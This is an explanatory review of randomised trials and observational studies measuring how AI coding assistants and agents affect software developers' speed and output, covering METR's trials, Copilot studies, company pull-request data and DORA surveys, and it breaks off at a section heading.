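People who say that AI saves them time have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. In a randomised trial, researchers instead compare work done with AI to work done without it. They assign developers or tasks to the two groups at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and researchers can attribute a difference in speed to the tool.

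The early trials found that AI made developers faster. In 2025, METR found that it slowed down a group of experienced developers. METR's next trial suggested that AI sped up developers again, but the result was hard to trust because a growing share of developers didn't want to work without AI by then.

### Three early trials

In a 2023 experiment, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 developers through the freelancing website Upwork to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Developers with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by instructing AI, found that this was the most frequently repeated productivity figure, although it rests on a single short exercise.

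In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 full-time Google engineers a more realistic task, a complex assignment of the kind large companies deal with. Engineers with three AI features took about 21% less time than those without them.

The largest early trials measured developers' ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers access to Copilot, which was then still an autocomplete tool. Cui, Demirer and colleagues pooled the results for 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* and found that those who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%, and the results varied between companies. Less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained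 more from it.

This trial counted tasks, while the other two timed them. If the tasks and working hours stayed the same, completing 26% more tasks would mean spending 21% less time on each, close to Google's figure. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), some other randomised experiments in ordinary work found no significant change in merged pull requests, while others found a significant increase.

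### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, saw two problems with this evidence. Exercises like the web server are artificial, because the developers could see the tests their server had to pass and the AI had probably learned from many similar programs. Counting pull requests or lines of code can mislead, because developers can split the same work into smaller pieces or write longer code that does the same thing.

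METR therefore timed developers on real tasks that they had defined before knowing whether they could use AI. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, with 1.1 million lines of code on average. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and the trial went like this:

1. Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and other work they wanted to do on their project, in pieces of up to two hours.
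2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. If so, they could choose any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise they had to do without generative AI, including autocomplete.
4. They did the work, submitted a pull request, made any changes that reviewers asked for, and reported the total time. They usually recorded their screens as well.

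They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. To compare the two groups, the researchers had to allow for the fact that some tasks were much bigger than others. In outline, they used this equation:

log T = α + βA + γ log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and ε is random variation. α, β and γ are numbers estimated from the data. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, so a negative β would mean AI saved time.

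On average, tasks with AI took 34% longer than tasks without it, but judging by the forecasts, the tasks with AI also happened to be slightly harder. After adjustment for this difference, they took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

Nobody had expected this. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and results would look like this:

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
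|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They misjudged how AI would affect their speed, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

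### Why AI slowed these developers down

The researchers labelled what the developers were doing in a sample of the screen recordings. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other nine. The five likely causes fit together:

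- The developers already knew their projects very well, so there was less for AI to help with. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such settings.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.
- Its output was often not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote.
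- They overestimated how much AI was helping, which may explain why they kept using it when they were free to stop.

The trial was too small to test these causes separately, so the researchers treat them as suggestive.

One participant maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in about a million lines of JavaScript. He did 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed. When he asked Cursor's agent to write tests, it didn't follow conventions shown in many examples in nearby folders, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his instructions. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong again. On another task, a model kept adding a constant that isn't in the web standard he was implementing.

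One batch of tests took him 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the hour he had estimated. A single overrun proves little, since he also misjudged tasks without AI. But he enjoyed the repetitive work more with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. If other developers felt the same way, they may have mistaken more pleasant work for faster work. Becker and colleagues consider the evidence unclear on whether developers trading speed for ease contributed to the slowdown.

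### Objections and replies

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and critics suggested that the developers needed more practice. But those with earlier Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The jsdom maintainer, who was new to agents, didn't think his inexperience mattered much because he found the agent easy to learn. These findings don't rule out a benefit from hundreds of hours of practice, and comparisons within a group of 16 people are imprecise.

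Another objection is that the developers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI. But they believed AI was making them faster, so any bias from this belief would probably have made their times with AI look shorter. Other outcome measures also showed a similar slowdown. Hourly pay gave the developers no reason to hurry, but this was equally true with and without AI.

The recordings suggest that developers rarely broke the rule against using AI. The researchers found AI use in only three of 54 recordings where they had forbidden it. Developers did not use AI in 16.4% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed.

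It is harder to rule out that developers did more work on tasks where they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on those tasks. If the extra lines added useful tests or features, the additional time was not all wasted. But the code may just have been wordier, and developers who said their tasks had grown slowed down less than the others.

Even if the measurement is right, the result applies to a narrow group. Becker and colleagues say that it is consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reconciles the trials in the same way, arguing that AI helps most when tasks are clearly defined and when developers know less about the code. This is plausible, and less experienced developers gained more in the three-company trial, which supports it. But METR's trial also used different tools in a different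 year, so comparing it with the others can't show which difference mattered.

The result also reflects the models available at the time. Another participant said a few months later that the models had improved so much that he found it hard to believe they would still slow him down. He also said he had kept some important or daunting tasks out of the study, in case he was randomly assigned to do them without AI. Developers withholding tasks became a serious problem in METR's next trial.

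### The follow-up trial

In August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common among open-source developers, METR started a larger trial with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original study. The 47 new participants came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

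| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the new estimates mean that AI saved time in both groups, although both intervals include zero. The change among returning developers is striking, but only ten of the original 16 came back, and they may not be typical. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

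METR's main concern is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks studied differ from those left out. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Another avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

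To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three:

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary tasks | 7 | 6.3 | 10% |
| Three tasks well suited to AI | 3 | 0.6 | 80% |
| All ten | 10 | 6.9 | 31% |

If she withholds the three tasks that suit AI best, the trial finds a saving of 10% when the true figure is 31%. If she submits one of the three, it finds 19%. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because it only balances the tasks that enter the trial. Recruiting a thousand developers who behaved like her would make the estimate very precise, but it would still be too low.

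Some developers also didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the tasks that turn out to be slow by hand, the finished ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves these developers. This assumes that AI saves the most time on the tasks they withheld. Developers chose those tasks by how much time they expected AI to save, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. They might also withhold a task because it is tedious by hand, even if AI saves little time on it. However, a developer who expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to 2 could be far off and still save a lot of time. METR's conclusion is reasonable, but the data don't show how far the true saving exceeds the estimates.

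Agents also made time harder to measure. If a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its result, and does something else for the 40 minutes it works, the task could count as 10 minutes or 50. Participants who worked this way told METR they found it hard to report their time. Some also said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

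### Faster work and more valuable work

Even a perfect measure of time saved wouldn't show how much more a developer achieves. When AI makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, including tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. If AI halves the time a pull request takes and she still spends half her day on each activity, she finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

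There are three ways to calculate her gain:

- *Her old workload* took eight hours and would now take six. By this measure her productivity has risen by 33%.
- *Her new workload* takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, which gives a gain of 50%.
- *The value of her work* has risen by an amount between these two. If value equals the square root of documents times pull requests, so that each is worth little without the other, the gain is 41%.

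The choice of measure matters more as AI speeds up particular tasks. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% measured on the old workload, 200% on the new one and 124% in value. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. These tasks can make the time saving look enormous even though their results are worth little.

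*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this ranking. It assumes that people divide their time to get the most value and know how much time AI saves on each task. A developer who wrongly believes AI is making her faster could spend more time on the wrong tasks, and the ranking might then not hold.

Cadillac tasks appear to be common in practice. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study from November, engineers described much of their agent use as exploration, work in unfamiliar code or tasks they would otherwise have put off. This resembles the extra work that Anthropic's staff reported.

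### What 349 workers told METR

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers as well as researchers, academics, students, founders and managers, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. The reported gain in speed was larger than the gain in value, as we would expect from the engineer's example.

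METR gives several reasons to treat these answers with caution:

- The respondents may be unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while the response rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts.
- People are bad at this kind of estimate. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated the time AI saved by about 40 percentage points.
- Two of the value questions should have given roughly the same answer but didn't.
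- Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could find public results of the work for two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

METR's staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group. METR suspects that knowing about the 2025 trial made its staff more realistic, but they may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps less with.

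The respondents were fairly consistent in other ways. For example, the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. But this measures how much they like the tools rather than how much more they produce, and employers receive most of the value of extra output. The survey is therefore decent evidence of what people believe about AI.

Another method uses a language model to estimate the time saved, instead of asking people about their own speed. METR (2026) had a model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff spent gave a time-savings factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the real gain is much lower. Epoch AI used a similar method for engineers working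 with Codex and also describes its result as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Both studies measure the gain on the new workload, which gives the largest gain of the three calculations.

### Impressions are rosier than measurements

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used about five of them. Studies recorded even task completion time in different ways, as measured minutes, a percentage guess or a rating on a scale. Some questionnaires asked only whether people agreed that AI had improved their productivity, so someone it had slowed down would give the same answer as someone who had noticed no change.

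The reviewers sorted 167 results from the 27 studies that dealt explicitly with productivity:

| Type of measure | Results | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived by developers | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| Objective | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |

Of the results based on general tendencies, 81% were positive, compared with 54% of those with a statistical test. METR's 2025 trial compared developers' beliefs about their speed with their own measured speed, but the difference between belief and measurement seems to appear throughout the literature.

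The count records only the direction of each result, so a 5% saving has the same weight as a 50% one. Some studies also contributed several results, and the reviewers call their statistical comparison exploratory. Still, more than half of the objective results and nearly all the results about time were positive. The slowdown METR found is therefore unusual, although its trial was more careful than most.

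The review also shows how little is known about when AI helps. Junior developers usually gained more than senior ones, whose results were mixed, and gains tended to shrink as tasks became more complex. The studies discussed 44 factors that might have influenced their results, but 21 of these were discussed only in METR's trial.

### Trials with agents in 2026

Experiments lag behind the tools. METR notes in its survey that, apart from its own two trials, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 studies of agents are small, measure something other than speed, or have not yet reported results.

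In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a few developers at a company did six robotics tasks, with two people using an agent on each task and two working without AI. The agent users took at least as long on every task and finished only three of their 12 attempts within the time limit. On one 30-minute task, both agent users ran out of time, while the developers without AI finished in 14 and 26 minutes. The agent helped a little with documentation, where nobody finished in time but the agent users got further. With so few people, a difference in skill could explain the results, but they suggest that agents can still struggle with specialised work.

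*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared groups of users online and tested their accuracy and understanding, but not their speed. Agents improved the accuracy of users' first solutions but not of their later extensions to them, and users with agents understood the code less well.

A much larger trial took place in August 2026 at an Indian IT services company. Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered the design as *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* but have not posted results in the registry. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees to three groups and expected about 5,000 to attend. One group worked without AI, one used GitHub Copilot with only Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model, and one used Copilot with a choice of Haiku or stronger Claude models. Employees without coding skills were always placed in one of the two AI groups.

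Each participant had two sessions of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each. Participants received a precise specification in one session and had to work out the requirements from an interview with a non-programmer in the other. Hidden tests determined the score, so the main result will combine speed with correctness.

This design avoids METR's problem with withheld tasks, because everyone got the same ones. The company also switched off participants' existing AI tools without warning, which made it harder for AI enthusiasts to avoid taking part. But the researchers removed every task that the strongest model could solve on its first try when given the written specification, so the trial will leave out work on which AI might save the most time. The application was also new to all participants, so the results won't settle whether agents help developers who know their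 codebase as well as METR's participants knew theirs.

### Designs that are still possible

METR has proposed several changes to its own method, including shorter experiments with higher pay. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests other comparisons, some of which don't require anyone to give up AI. Each option has a different weakness:

| Design | Comparison | Main weakness |
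|---|---|---|
| Developers choose tasks, chance assigns AI | The same person's tasks with and without AI | People withhold tasks they don't want to do by hand |
| Chance assigns AI to developers | People who always use AI and people who never do | Enthusiasts decline to join, and small effects are harder to detect |
| Researchers set the tasks | The same tasks with and without AI | The tasks may differ from developers' real work |
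| Old timings | People with AI now and people timed before AI | The tasks are dated, and AI can often do them alone |
| Successive models | People with one model and people with the next | It shows only the latest gain |
| AI with and without a person | A developer using AI and the AI alone | It shows what the person adds, not what AI saves |

Comparing successive models looks the most practical for repeated use. Every developer gets AI, so they have little reason to refuse to take part, and researchers can keep writing new tasks. According to the LessWrong post, this would cost roughly $10,000 per model for 50 tasks of about an hour each.

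Researchers could also combine the results for successive models, but only if developers kept doing the same tasks. If each of two successive models cut the time by 20%, the combined saving would be 36%. In practice, developers' tasks change. Engineers used to build simple parts of web pages by hand, for example, until a 2024 model largely took over that work. AI companies also train new models on tasks that are easy to specify and check, and researchers would choose the same kinds of tasks for a trial, so the measured gain could be larger than the gain in developers' daily work.

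## What happened to output when companies adopted coding agents?

Randomised trials of coding agents have become harder to run because many developers refuse to work without AI. Companies record every pull request, though, so researchers can study how output changed when developers started using agents. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly number of merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, but some of that growth could have come from hiring. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers have had to find a comparison for the new output without random assignment.

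### An order to double merged pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It used records from Cursor and Claude Code to identify the month in which each developer started using AI. The main analysis covers the 564 developers active in at least three months. According to the records, 451 of them used AI at some point and 113 never did.

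The company reached its target in the tenth month. Throughput, measured as pull requests per active developer per month, rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The 246 developers who were active throughout the study increased their throughput even more, by a factor of 2.3, so new staff don't explain the increase.

Little changed when the officer gave the order. Most of the increase came later, after individual developers had started using AI.

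### Comparing early and late starters

Because developers started in different months, the researchers could use difference-in-differences. This method compares the change among people who adopt a tool with the change among those who did not adopt it at that time.

Suppose three developers each complete 20 pull requests in June. Asha starts using AI in July, Ben starts in August, and Carla never does. AI adds three pull requests in a developer's first month and six in the second. The company is also improving its testing system, which adds two more pull requests per developer each month.

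| Developer | Starts using AI | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | July | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Ben | August | 20 | 22 | 27 |
| Carla | Never | 20 | 22 | 24 |

Asha's output rises by five in July. Ben and Carla, who aren't using AI yet, each gain two, so the estimated effect of AI is three, which is correct. In August, Ben starts using AI and gains five, while Carla, who still isn't using it, gains two, so comparing them also gives three. But Asha gains five again in August because her benefit from AI is still growing, so comparing Ben with her would wrongly give an estimate of zero.

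An ordinary regression can mix both kinds of comparison. Two newer methods, one by Callaway and Sant'Anna and the other by Borusyak and colleagues, compare new users only with people who haven't started. He and colleagues tried both, but their preferred model is a regression that also allows the gain to grow with use:

log yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β₁Aᵢₜ + β₂ log(1 + Cᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests by developer i in month t. αᵢ is that developer's usual level, and δₜ accounts for anything that affects all developers that month, such as a holiday. Aᵢₜ is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 if not. Cᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the number of lines AI had written for the developer by the end of the previous month, and εᵢₜ is random variation. β₁ measures the jump when someone starts using AI, and β₂ measures how the gain grows with accumulated use.

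The method measures the effect of AI only if users and non-users would have followed parallel trends without it. Throughput was flat in the months before developers started using AI, which supports this assumption. The main threat is another change that begins in the same month as AI use. For example, a developer might decide in September to meet the target, install Claude Code and start working in the evenings. The estimated effect of AI would then include the effects of the new goal and the evening work.

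### How the gain grew

In the preferred model, throughput rises by about 12% when a developer starts using AI. At the level of use the company had reached in April 2026, the total gain is 46%, which the researchers treat as their main estimate.

The formula implies that much of the growth comes early. With the published coefficients, a developer gains about 33% after AI has written 1,000 lines for them and 46% after 50,000. Developers at this company changed an average of 12,505 lines a month by the end of the study, so a heavy user could pass 1,000 lines within days. The 12% is best read as the gain in the first month. However, the early growth follows from the formula's use of a logarithm, and a separate analysis that estimated each month's gain without assuming a curve produced a less even pattern. Throughput was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months of use, 1.55 times after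 six and 1.99 times after nine. These figures are probably higher because that analysis did not adjust for month-by-month changes across the company.

It is also uncertain whether using AI causes the gain. Developers who complete more work with AI also accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output could cause heavy use. He and colleagues therefore trust the direction of this relationship more than its size. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor and found a gain in speed that lasted only two months, according to *Cursor Enterprise Case Studies*.

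The estimates vary a lot with the method:

| Estimate | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Company average, no controls | 109% |
| Gain at April 2026 use, without monthly controls | 72% |
| Gain at April 2026 use, with monthly controls | 46% |
| Average gain since starting, without monthly controls | 42% |
| Average gain since starting, with monthly controls | 22% |
| Average gain, Callaway–Sant'Anna | 18% (not significant) |
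| Average gain, Borusyak | 14% (borderline) |

The researchers argue that the last two estimates are too low because throughput rose steeply across the whole company in early 2026, and these methods count that rise as a general trend over time instead of an effect of AI. This argument is only partly convincing. If people who weren't using AI also sped up, something else may have helped everyone. But 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written, and counting them as users raises the 42% estimate to 51%. The evidence that AI increased throughput here is strong, but the increase could plausibly be anywhere from modest to very large.

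### When the count becomes the target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer with a target for pull requests could split her work into smaller pull requests, choose easy tasks, or ask colleagues with the same target to approve her changes quickly. This problem is similar to reward hacking in training, except that here people have the incentive.

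He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had inflated the number of pull requests by splitting up their work. Splitting would have made pull requests smaller, but the median grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The number of files per pull request stayed about the same. The longer pull requests could still just contain wordier code.

The researchers estimate that pull requests for new features grew 2.1-fold and those for bug fixes 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, so the increase was not just in routine chores. They sorted pull requests by title and branch name, and a third fitted no category. AI writes more uniform titles than people do, which may have made some kinds of work easier to recognise. Without the company's list of reported bugs, nobody can tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones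 that AI had introduced.

Some of the gain came from developers working more. They were active on 15.2 days a month by the end, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside their normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days explain about a third of the jump when developers started using AI, but at most a fifth of the total gain. Most of the gain came from developers finishing more per active day, with pull requests rising from 1.4 to 2.5.

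The timing is also reassuring, because people trying to please their managers would probably have changed their habits soon after June 2025, whether or not they used AI. These checks are good evidence that developers produced more code and didn't just relabel it, but they can't show whether the code was worth writing. Pull request counts also leave out design, meetings and mentoring, so a senior engineer who spends a week helping others may appear to have done nothing.

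### Who gained

The increase was similar at most levels of seniority, but it depended strongly on the age of the code:

| Group | Increase after starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Engineers below senior level | 27% |
| Senior engineers | 42% |
| Staff engineers | 39% |
| Principal engineers | 38% |
| Managers | 86% |
| Work in repositories created before 2022 | 12% (not significant) |
| Work in repositories created since 2022 | 44% |

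The differences among the four engineering levels are not statistically significant, and there were only 16 principal engineers. Managers had the largest percentage increase, probably because many had written little code before. For example, a manager who goes from two pull requests a month to four doubles her output with only two more pull requests.

The small gain in older repositories fits METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI on large, mature projects. Age may not be the cause, though, because the company's newer repositories also use more modern technology, which AI may handle better.

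### The cost in review

By the end of the study, AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold because the company had more active developers and higher throughput. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

The company handled this mostly by giving review to software. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84% and overtook the share with a human review within months of the order. Human review became both rarer and lighter. Taking 100 pull requests before the order as the starting point, the reported shares imply roughly these numbers:

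| Human review | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

When people did review AI-written pull requests, merging took about 20% longer after the first human review than it did for other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones also received about 9% more comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have needed more time to understand them, though the changes could also have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

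Delays across the company eventually shrank because a smaller share of pull requests received a written human comment. Among those that did, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

The researchers detected no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier work stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, and developers weren't disproportionately likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. But a team usually reverts a change only after someone notices a serious problem, and fewer people were now reading the code closely. Rapid growth in pull requests also lowers the revert share for a while, because the newest changes have had less time to fail. The flat revert share is therefore weak evidence about faults that take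 months to appear, or about whether the code will be harder to maintain.

### An unlimited budget

Developers at this company could spend as much as they liked on AI tools. Claude Code spending per developer rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while throughput rose 1.7-fold. The cost per pull request therefore rose from roughly $1.60 to $19, not counting Cursor or the time of engineers and reviewers.

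Even $856 a month is small compared with an engineer's salary, so the extra output may have been well worth the money. But the gain was largest among heavy users, and a company with a spending cap might not reach the same level of use. The company studied was also enthusiastic about AI, had many new repositories and was willing to rebuild its review process. He et al. therefore regard their result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

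### The same engineers in different weeks

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared the same 16,223 Microsoft engineers across 43 weeks in 2025, rather than comparing users with non-users. It tested whether an engineer completed more pull requests in weeks of heavy Copilot use than in weeks without it. The study counted suggestions from Copilot, prompts from the engineer and accepted suggestions as interactions with Copilot.

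| Copilot interactions in the week | Share of weeks | Pull requests compared with weeks of no use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | – |
| 1–41 | 22.6% | +21% |
| 42–164 | 22.5% | +39% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +41% |

These figures hold constant the time the engineer spent in code editors and web browsers, because otherwise a busy week would raise both Copilot use and output. They therefore measure the gain in output per hour of work. If Copilot also saves time that the engineer uses to write more code, the estimate leaves out that extra output.

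Heilman and colleagues ran seven checks for other explanations. Using Copilot in programs such as Word and Teams did not predict more pull requests, so the result doesn't just reflect weeks when people felt like using AI. An engineer's Copilot use barely predicted teammates' output, so a shared deadline is an unlikely cause. The difference was greatest for large pull requests, which rose by 70% in the weeks of heaviest use, so engineers were not merely splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

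The main threat is that the work changes from week to week. An engineer writing a new feature would get many suggestions from Copilot and might finish several pull requests. If she spends the next week tracing one obscure bug, both numbers fall, even if her time in the editor is the same and Copilot made no difference to her speed.

Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests in weeks of heavy Copilot use. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that engineers weren't writing more code at the expense of reviewing, but it could also mean that engineers got more of everything done in those weeks. The study is useful evidence that the relationship isn't due to better engineers using Copilot more, but Copilot probably didn't cause all of the 41%. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Their data cover Copilot in code editors, including autocomplete,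 so the result isn't an estimate for agents alone.

### When Cursor made its agent the default

Organisations merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code, with no substantial rise in reverts or later bug fixes, according to *University of Chicago Study Reveals AI Agents Boost Developer Output by 39%*. The study, by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, used Cursor's own data and covered 15 weeks after the change.

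Individual developers didn't choose when the default changed, so a developer who suddenly decides to work harder is less of a problem here than in He and colleagues' design. But the organisations did choose to use Cursor. If their output was already growing faster than that of the comparison organisations, the estimate would include growth that would have happened without the agent.

Nearly two thirds of first messages in Sarkar's study asked the agent to write code, LeadDev reports, while others asked it to explain errors or draw up a plan. More experienced developers planned more often before coding. Their acceptance rate for the agent's work was also 6% higher for each standard deviation of experience, according to Plushcap. In the three-company trial of autocomplete, by contrast, less experienced developers gained more. Agents may be more useful to developers who can specify a task and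 judge the result, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't by itself show a larger gain.

### DORA's surveys and the expected dip

DORA, a research programme at Google, studies how organisations deliver software. Its 2025 survey drew on nearly 5,000 technology professionals (InfoQ, 2026). *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports higher throughput with AI, but often lower stability. DORA's measure of instability reflects how often changes to live software cause problems, which a count of merged pull requests doesn't include. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that speed improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

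Well-run teams may both adopt AI more readily and deliver software faster, which is the main reason to doubt that AI adoption causes faster delivery. The survey also relies on respondents' descriptions of their own organisations, and people often overestimate how much AI has helped them.

Google's newest DORA report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is a guide to estimating financial returns. It describes AI as an amplifier that helps organisations with good testing and clear workflows and worsens the problems of those without them. It also predicts a "J-curve", in which productivity falls at first because developers must learn the tools, check more code and adapt later steps such as testing. Google bases this expectation on other kinds of organisational change and says the depth and length of the dip are unpredictable.

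At the company He and colleagues studied, throughput rose rather than dipped in the first month developers used AI. Merged pull requests increased steadily throughout, but those counts would miss much of the burden DORA refers to, such as reviewers' extra hours. Review delays got worse before they improved.

### Better models or more practice?

The models improved while developers were learning to use them, so either change could explain why gains grew. Companies that adopt agents late should get most of the benefit at once if better models caused the growth, but they will need many months to catch up if practice caused it.

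He and colleagues tried to separate the two by holding each developer's accumulated use constant and estimating the change in throughput after each of three releases: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 generation of models. The results made no sense as effects of better models. Throughput appeared to fall by 12% after the first release and by 19% after the second, then rise by 85% after the third. As a check, the researchers tested a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model had come out, and found a fall of 21%.

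All three releases came while AI use was rising steeply across the company, so the calculation couldn't separate the effect of better models from the effects of heavier use or anything else that changed in those months. Records of which model each developer used probably wouldn't have solved this problem, because people switched gradually while also using the tools more. The positive relationship between accumulated use and throughput may therefore include some benefit from better models.

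Heilman and colleagues' study doesn't separate them either. It removes the effects of anything that affects all engineers in the same week, including a new model, and reports an average over 43 weeks. Sarkar's estimate is for a change in the default tool, and 15 weeks is a short time to observe the effects of practice.

Giving different models to similar people at the same time would isolate the effect of the model. The August 2026 trial in India partly does this, because one group could use only a small Claude model and another could choose stronger ones. Measuring the effect of practice would require the same people to use the same model for months. Few companies would want to hold back better models for that long, but He and colleagues suggest that researchers could learn something similar from companies that introduce the tools at different times.

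## Why do large gains in code lead to small gains in released software?

He et al. measured merged pull requests, but most users get a change only after someone releases it. Demirer et al. tracked the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, from lines of code to releases. Those who took up AI tools wrote several times as much code, while releases rose by perhaps 30%. Demirer et al. attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it.

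### A match from the year before

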